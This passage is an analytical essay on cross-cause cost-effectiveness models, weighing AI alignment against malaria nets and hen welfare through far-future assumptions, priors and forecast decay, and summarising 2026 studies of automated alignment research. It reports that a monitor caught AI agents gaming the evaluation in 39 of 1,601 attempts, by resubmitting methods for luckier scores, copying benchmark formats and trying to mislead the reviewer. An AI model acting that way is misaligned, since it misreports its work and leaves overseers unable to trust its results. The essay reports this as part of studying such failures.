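Rethink Priorities' 2026 model largely assumes a time of perils. In the model, a grant changes the present risk, possibly only temporarily, which changes the probability that civilisation survives to each later year and realises that year's value. Duffy explains that the model uses this assumption because it makes the calculation over the far future manageable and because people who work on catastrophic risk would regard it as a fair picture of their field. She also calls it a weakness, since the risk might be flat or rise and fall many times. She hopes future versions will include other trajectories.

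The model divides the future into six periods, with boundaries at 5, 10, 20, 100 and 500 years, and each worldview has its own weights for them. The last period has no end. In the March data that Rethink Priorities published, that period's entries for funds that reduce extinction risk are around 10³² years of human life per $1 million.

The AI fund's score corresponds to about 1.1 × 10³¹ years of life per $1 million, more than humanity could plausibly live on Earth. Even if $1 million could remove a 100% risk of extinction, eight billion people would have to survive for about 10²¹ years to live that many, which is a hundred billion times the present age of the universe. The model must therefore assume a vastly larger population. In the 2023 model, averting extinction was worth about 8 × 10¹² years of life by default. Rethink Priorities' two values for human survival therefore differ by a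 factor of at least 10¹⁸.

One reader asked whether the results could depend heavily on whether the last period gets any weight at all, and Duffy confirmed that they could. In the March data, a risk-neutral donor who cared only about humans would have to give that period a weight below about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ before GiveWell's fund could outrank the AI fund, even ignoring the AI fund's benefits in earlier periods. Lowering the weight from 10% to 1% doesn't change that ranking, but lowering it to zero may reverse it.

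Rethink Priorities relies on its mix of worldviews to limit the problem. Five of them, with 30% of the credence, ignore effects beyond 100 years. Duffy called these five "clueless", but admitted that the period weights did a poor job of separating cluelessness from views that give special weight to people who already exist. The distinction matters for alignment because a donor who cares only about present people has a firm reason to ignore effects after about a century, while one who is clueless about the far future might count those effects if better evidence appeared.

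Near-term horizons may also favour health work because of how the model times the benefits. About 90% of the years of life that GiveWell's fund saves fall in the first five-year period, although a young child it saves might live for another 60 years. The model seems to count all of a child's remaining years at the time the child is saved, while it counts the benefit of avoiding extinction year by year. If so, a donor who weighted only the first five years would count the whole remaining life of a child saved by the fund, but only five years of life for each person saved from extinction.

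### Could aligned AI lower the risk for good?

One user of the 2023 model thought a few decades was too short, because a project might help to build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people that does what they intend) and so affect the risk for a very long time. A developer suggested setting the risk very low after the next century and treating the project as a small boost to the eventual discovery of such an AI.

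That works if the only possibilities are extinction and a safe world with aligned AI, which again assumes a time of perils. The developer acknowledged that neither outcome may be inevitable. Humanity might also survive without aligned AI and remain in danger. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, then stays at 20% in every later century without aligned AI but drops to 1% with it. The future is worth four centuries without aligned AI and 80 with it. A project that raises the chance of aligned AI by one percentage point then gains 0.76 centuries, over seven times as much as removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain if later risk stayed at 20%.

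The 2023 model leaves out such changes of trajectory, which its developer thought might be hugely significant but hard to model with any confidence. This omission probably leads the model to undervalue successful alignment work. A project that backfired could also do permanent harm, for example by helping the wrong people gain lasting control of powerful AI, so including permanent effects would increase both the potential benefits and the potential harms.

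### Are the default futures too small?

One critic of the thousand-year cutoff estimated that surviving the time of perils would be as valuable as 10⁷⁰ happy human lives, with nearly all of that value coming from sources other than biological humans. On this view, the 2023 model undervalued long-term projects by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

A developer agreed that the model underestimated the value of the far future, and guessed that its expected value might be infinite or undefined. But users who extend the horizon can assume that people spread at nearly the speed of light and settle every brown dwarf, with a quintillion minds around each star. They can also raise the population to represent minds that run faster than ours. The tool can represent only static or cubic growth, and it breaks down in the very distant future. Another user found it difficult to enter very large populations.

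The assumed size of the future matters when comparing extinction-risk work with health or animal work, but it leaves some other decisions unchanged. If an alignment project and a biosecurity project reduce extinction risk over the same period, multiplying the value of survival by 10²⁰ multiplies both estimates equally, so it doesn't help a donor choose between them.

The loss from extinction also depends on what would come after it. Another commenter guessed that only 1% of human extinctions would be existential catastrophes. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly five and a half million years ago, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so another intelligent species could have plenty of time to evolve. AI systems might also outlive us and create something of value. Someone replied with an estimate of 10% and added that control by humans would still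 be preferable. For alignment, the loss from a takeover is the difference in value between the future humans would have had and the one the AI would create. Modellers who assume that the AI's future would be worth nothing should state that assumption.

### How safe the future would have to be

A critic of astronomical estimates calculated that a population of ten billion people who each live for a century would need an extinction risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century to reach 10⁷⁰ lives. By comparison, superforecasters in one forecasting tournament put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%.

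The requirement is less extreme if the population grows. If it started at ten billion and grew with the cube of the number of centuries, a risk of around 10⁻¹⁵ per century would be low enough. But a population growing at that rate would eventually run out of reachable space, and the risk would still have to stay extremely low for a very long time.

The person who proposed the figure of 10⁷⁰ lives was confident that the risk would be practically zero once humanity reached technological maturity. They argued that even if that were unlikely, most of the expected value would still lie in the safest futures, because a 1% chance of 10⁷⁰ lives is an expected 10⁶⁸ lives.

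The critic answered that people tend to give similar probabilities to futures of 10⁵⁰ and 10⁷⁰ lives because they don't understand how such futures would come about, and that the true probabilities may be vastly different. If a future ten times as large is always a tenth as likely, the lower probability offsets the extra value. The table shows the expected number of lives under two ways of spreading probability over the range from 10¹⁰ to 10⁷⁰ lives.

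| How probability is spread | Expected lives |
|---|---|
| Every tenfold range is equally likely | 7 × 10⁶⁷ |
| Each tenfold range is a tenth as likely as the one below it | 1.4 × 10¹² |

The two guesses allow for the same possible futures, but the values they give for survival differ by more than 55 orders of magnitude. In the first row, the upper limit determines almost all of the result. The critic considered the choice of shape somewhat arbitrary and didn't want priorities to depend on it, which is reasonable when almost no evidence favours one shape over the other.

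Another participant thought the time of perils also affects tractability. If nearly all the risk falls within the next few centuries, people alive now are well placed to reduce it, whereas they could do little about risk spread over a million years. The critic doubted that closeness in time is the right measure, because a short time of perils probably means very rapid change, which makes it harder to predict what a project will do. Both points seem right, but the first raises the estimate for alignment while the second lowers it.

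### The long-run effects of health and animal work

Both of Rethink Priorities' models count the consequences of avoiding extinction into the distant future but don't count similarly distant effects for other causes. In the March data for the 2026 model, the years of life saved by GiveWell's fund stop after a century. Rethink Priorities lists flow-through effects, the indirect results of a project, among the model's omissions and plans to add them. Critics objected that when distant effects are left out for other causes, extending the horizon makes the comparison worse because it raises only the estimate for alignment.

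Shulman illustrates how large such effects could be with the example of someone who saved a child from drowning 10,000 years ago, when about seven million people were alive, and gave the child 20 more years of life. In so small a population, one more person might have brought all later progress forward by 1/500,000 of a year. With seven billion people alive today, that head start would add about 14,000 years of life, 700 times the 20 years the child gained.

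A commenter replied that this only makes things happen sooner, and that reaching a dangerous technology earlier doesn't make it safer, now that people create most of the risk themselves. The commenter added that each year of delay loses only about one part in ten billion of the resources humanity might eventually use. Another commenter with a similar view would count only the effect of health and animal work on economic growth, which is usually negligible, unless the work had a specific way to greatly influence the distant future.

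One possible mechanism is economic growth, if its pace affects the risk from AI. Even a small effect would limit alignment's advantage. The megaproject lowers extinction risk by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per dollar. If a dollar spent on health lowered it by a millionth as much, alignment could be at most about a million times as cost-effective, however large the future was, because the value of that future would multiply both estimates. But nobody knows whether health work lowers or raises the risk, and the critic who made this argument admitted not knowing which GiveWell's charities do. The same goes for animal campaigns, which might change how people treat animals for generations. Duffy says Rethink Priorities doesn't yet have a framework for analysing indirect effects equally across all projects.

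Thorstad also mentions work by the economist Maya Eden on models in which the population can keep growing for a long time. In these models, it can be very important to start that growth early, for instance by raising children or investing in the economy. Reducing existential risk becomes relatively less valuable if it draws people and money away from those activities, and substantially less valuable in some of Eden's models.

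## The evidence behind the inputs

Whatever horizon a modeller chooses, the evidence behind the other inputs is strongest for nets, weaker for hens and weakest for alignment.

### One input from each cause

GiveWell recently made its largest grant ever, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that a net cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56% per year of effective protection, depending on the location. That range comes from a systematic review of trials, and the trials GiveWell relies on are about 30 years old.

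GiveWell therefore looked for the effect in the country itself. Provinces distribute nets at different times, so its researchers compared nearby households on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. The campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths. GiveWell also hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. The same survey data showed that more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign, but only about 50% did after two years. This drop helped persuade GiveWell to pay for more frequent distributions in up to five provinces.

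Some of the health inputs are much weaker. GiveWell assumes that for every death recorded as malaria, malaria contributed to another 0.75 deaths, a figure it calls a highly uncertain best guess. In its Ugandan estimate, 32% of the main benefits come from higher incomes later in life. The evidence for this income effect is two studies of past eradication campaigns, and GiveWell discounts their result by 70% because it has so little trust in them. If the effect doesn't exist, nets still do about two thirds as much good.

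Animal welfare campaigners can count the companies that promise to stop using cages, but they can't observe how much later those companies would have changed without a campaign. In 2016, Michael Dickens estimated this delay at 5 to 10 years. Lewis Bollard, a grantmaker who funds such campaigns, considered five years conservative. If the true figure is two and a half years, the campaigns did half as much good as a five-year estimate implies.

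The moral weight of a hen is even harder to estimate, because past campaigns provide no evidence about it. Dickens valued a day of a caged hen's suffering at a third of a day of human suffering. Rethink Priorities suggests trying the highest and lowest plausible weights to see whether the decision changes. It does here, since chicken campaigns rank well above the alignment megaproject under Duffy's main weights but below it under her lower ones.

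The megaproject's 2.7% chance of having any effect is a guess, unsupported by any trial or grant record, and the developers told users to trust it very little. The 40% AI discount in the 2026 model had a similarly informal origin.

### Discounting a weak estimate

One response is to treat each estimate as evidence of limited quality and combine it with a prior, which is what someone believed before seeing the estimate. The worse the evidence, the closer the answer stays to the prior. If both have the familiar bell shape on a logarithmic scale, the calculation is short:

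**weight on the estimate = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)**

The spread is how much projects differ under the prior, and the error is how far off the estimate is likely to be. Both are in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Suppose the prior is centred on 1 with a spread of one order of magnitude, and an estimate is 100, two orders higher. If the estimate's error is half an order of magnitude, the estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, and the updated value is 1.6 orders above the prior, or about 40. If the error is two orders, the weight is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, and the updated value is 0.4 orders above the prior, or about 2.5.

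This can reverse a ranking. With the same prior, GiveWell's funding bar drops from 21 DALYs per $1,000 to about 16 if its error is 0.3 orders of magnitude. The megaproject's estimate drops from 154 to about 2.7 if its error is two orders of magnitude, and it stays above the adjusted bar only if its error is below about 0.9 orders, a factor of eight. An estimate that multiplies several guesses could easily be off by more than that.

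However, these updated values are midpoints, so the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. When an estimate is poor, very high values remain possible, and they raise the average above the midpoint. With an error of two orders of magnitude, the megaproject's average is about 23, slightly above the bar of 20. A donor who maximises expected value should therefore discount weak evidence less than they would if they relied on the midpoints.

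### Dickens's prior, and the trouble with choosing one

Dickens applied this method across causes in 2016. He measured each project's benefit as a multiple of the direct benefit of giving people cash, and centred his prior on 1. He assumed errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude for bednets, 0.8 for animal campaigns and 2 for work on existential risk. The table shows some of his results, including one with a Pareto prior, under which extremely effective projects are much less rare.

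| Prior | Bednets | Animal campaigns | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 11 | 20,000 | 10⁴⁰ |
| Spread of 0.5 orders | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |
| Spread of 1 order | 9.0 | 419 | 100 million |
| Spread of 1.5 orders | 10 | 2,231 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Pareto | 8.5 | 743 | 6 × 10³⁰ |

The existential risk figure depends almost entirely on the prior and the assumed error, whereas the bednet figure hardly depends on the prior. If the prior had a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude and the error were five orders instead of two, existential risk work would score 2.5 and rank last. An error of five orders doesn't seem excessive for an estimate of 10⁴⁰.

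Dickens chose the spread of 0.5 partly because it gave answers he found reasonable, which he admitted was somewhat circular. In the full model he built with it, the estimate for AI safety research was about a hundred times that for animal advocacy before discounting, but about half afterward because the evidence for AI safety was weaker. AI safety came first only when he widened the prior to three orders of magnitude. Much of the value of animal advocacy in that model came from the hope that it would change how future societies treat animals, which is not well tested either. A commenter then argued that several inputs were wrong by orders of magnitude, and Dickens agreed to revise many of them.

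Another objection is that a narrow prior implies a strong claim about the world. If almost no project can be a million times as good as cash, then the future can't be both enormous and open to influence, and even tracking dangerous asteroids can't have been extraordinarily valuable. It seems odd to rule these out before looking at the evidence. The objection doesn't justify taking 10⁴⁰ at face value, but it does mean the prior needs its own defence. In alignment estimates, the choice of prior can determine the corrected result.

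### How quickly forecasts get worse

A model that measures impact on a logarithmic scale assumes that every project does some good, because the scale can only represent positive values. For alignment, this leaves out the possibility that the work does harm. David Bernard used a prior centred on zero, which allows for harm, in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a study of how much less weight a forecast deserves as it reaches further ahead.

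His data came from eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with results over 5 to 20 years. He used a statistical method to predict the later results from the earlier ones, then compared his predictions with the actual results. To avoid confusing distant questions with difficult ones, he compared forecasts of the same outcome made over different lengths of time. For example, a forecast of deworming's effect on income after ten years could use either two or six years of data.

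Forecasts got worse slowly, with the average squared error growing by 0.0009 a year, measured in units of the normal variation between people in the trial. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth. Bernard then extended the trend for thousands of years, which he called a heroic assumption. On that assumption, a predicted benefit keeps 10% of its value if it is 561 years away and 1% if it is 6,168 years away. If errors grow at the rate at the top of the interval, the 10% point comes after 158 years. It could come after 68 years if the growth in errors speeds up over time, or after 13,276 years if it slows down.

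Applying Bernard's central discount to each year of the megaproject's default future makes a thousand years count as about 177. The score falls from 154 to 27 DALYs per $1,000, just above GiveWell's bar. At the top of his interval, the thousand years count as about 71, and the score falls to 11, below the bar. If the 60 years that a rescued child might live are discounted the same way, the bar falls to about 15 in the first case and 9 in the second, so the megaproject stays ahead in both, though only narrowly in the second.

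This discount leaves out the main doubt about alignment. Bernard assumes that a forecast of the present has no error, which is reasonable when researchers have already seen a programme's early results, but nobody knows whether an alignment project will work at all. He also keeps the prior equally wide at every distance. If people should be more open-minded about the far future, and the prior widens as fast as the errors grow, distant forecasts don't lose any further weight.

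Bernard recommends giving the long-run results of models like the 2023 tool less weight than their short-run results. He adds that people should trust an estimate even less if its inputs already contain their own prior beliefs, since they would otherwise count those beliefs twice. Most inputs for alignment contain such beliefs.

### What could replace the guesses

GiveWell has begun to review its grants two to three years after making them. An alignment funder could at least check whether the grantee produced a working method, whether a developer adopted it, and whether it still worked on later systems.

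Such records could change an estimate considerably. The earlier breakdown of the 2.7% chance of success had three steps with a 30% chance each: a suitable level of difficulty, a solution, and adoption by AI companies. If past grants showed that companies adopt useful methods 60% of the time, the chance of success would double to 5.4% and the megaproject's score would rise to 308, though the chance of a suitable level of difficulty would still be a guess.

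Success rates from other research could help with the second step, although someone would have to choose which field to use. Computer security is similar to alignment in some ways because people keep finding new attacks on old defences. But a security researcher can usually test a defence on the system it has to protect, while an alignment researcher may have to rely on tests of a weaker system.

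Structured surveys of experts are another option. In the surveys behind most comparisons, experts estimate how likely extinction is, which is R in the general formula. Surveys would be more useful for tractability if experts estimated how much a particular budget would change each step and also made predictions that could be scored later. The result would still depend on how the answers were combined. If ten experts think that a programme would remove 0.01 basis points of risk and an eleventh thinks it would remove 10, the arithmetic mean is 0.92 basis points, while the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to one high answer, is 0.019.

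Experiments are the most direct source for the second step, and AI systems have started to run them.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to train other models to behave better. The ten targets included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to help with something harmful).

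For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small openly available model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. It could then try again, using its own results and those of the other agents. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

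The main measure was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. A method that raised a model's score on a benchmark from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. The agents had to improve the geometric average of this share across benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

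Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

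Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, which partly rewards luck, while the humans could not test and revise their ideas. In its headline figures for deception, Anthropic also compared the agents' best method (85%) with the average human method (20%), though the best human method came much closer.

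In another test that was closer to real use, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported, but the researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

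### Why this isn't a price for risk reduction

Each agent in the study cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors. Dividing $960 by the improvement in deception scores gives a cost per percentage point on those benchmarks. To convert that into a cost per basis point of extinction risk, one would need to know how much of the risk comes from the kind of deception the benchmarks measure, whether the fix would still work in a far more capable system, and whether the developer would have fixed the problem anyway.

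In the test on Opus 4.8, Anthropic's ordinary training had already produced a better score than the automated method did. The method might save a great deal of work, but for that model it added no measured safety beyond what users already had.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them existed. They acknowledge that the most dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have benchmarks, and they didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise a more serious problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was still misaligned. This is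 a reason to assign a higher probability to backfire in a cross-cause model, even if the agents excel on benchmarks.

Even a very favourable reading of the study has limited effect. In the example with three steps of 30% each, certainty that the project would find a solution raises the overall chance of success from 2.7% to 9%. The megaproject would then score 513 DALYs per $1,000, still below the 719 for chicken campaigns.

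### What faster progress would change

Automation could also make a donation buy more research. Besides the ten-failure study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers on the different problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, about 37 times the cost of running an agent.

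That makes a donation more valuable, but by much less than 37 times, because other funders can buy the same agents and each extra researcher-year removes less risk as the total grows. On the 7% curve, suppose 15,000 researcher-years of work are already done and another 5,000 are to come before the critical period. If every future dollar buys ten times as much research, a donation removes about 2.7 times as much risk as before. If every future dollar buys 37 times as much, the donation removes only about 2.9 times as much risk.

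Faster progress may also leave less time. A project that needs five years is useless if the decisive systems arrive in three. In the tenfold case, the donation is worth less than before if the chance that its results arrive in time falls by more than about 63%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) discusses whether AI can help alignment research as much as it helps developers build the next models. Chen and colleagues suspect that alignment could fall behind, because dangerous behaviour may appear only in tasks that take days, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If alignment did fall behind, the risk would rise, and a project that could still remove a fixed share of it would be worth more.

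### Have the models caught up?

The defaults in Rethink Priorities' 2023 model are far older than these experiments. The fund scores Rethink Priorities published for the 2026 model use data from 31 March, before both Anthropic's April announcement and the August study. The launch allocation was last revised in May, also before the August study. Rethink Priorities has since given each fund its own multiplier for the effects of AI developments, but this multiplier is a separate input from the chance that an AI grant reduces risk.

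An update would change the estimate of risk as well as the chance of success. Take the earlier example of three equally likely levels of difficulty, in which the megaproject can help only if alignment is moderately hard. Suppose the August results had a 90% chance of occurring if alignment is easy, 80% if it is moderately hard and 60% if it is very hard. These results would raise the probability of the middle case from 33% to 35%, and so the project's chance of having an effect from 2.7% to 2.8%. The average risk would fall from 17% to about 14%, because the very hard case would look less likely.

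The project's true value rises by about 4%, in line with the probability of the middle case. But a model that draws its inputs independently and treats the effect as a share of the risk would multiply the new 2.8% by the new 14% and lower its estimate of the project's value by about 12%.
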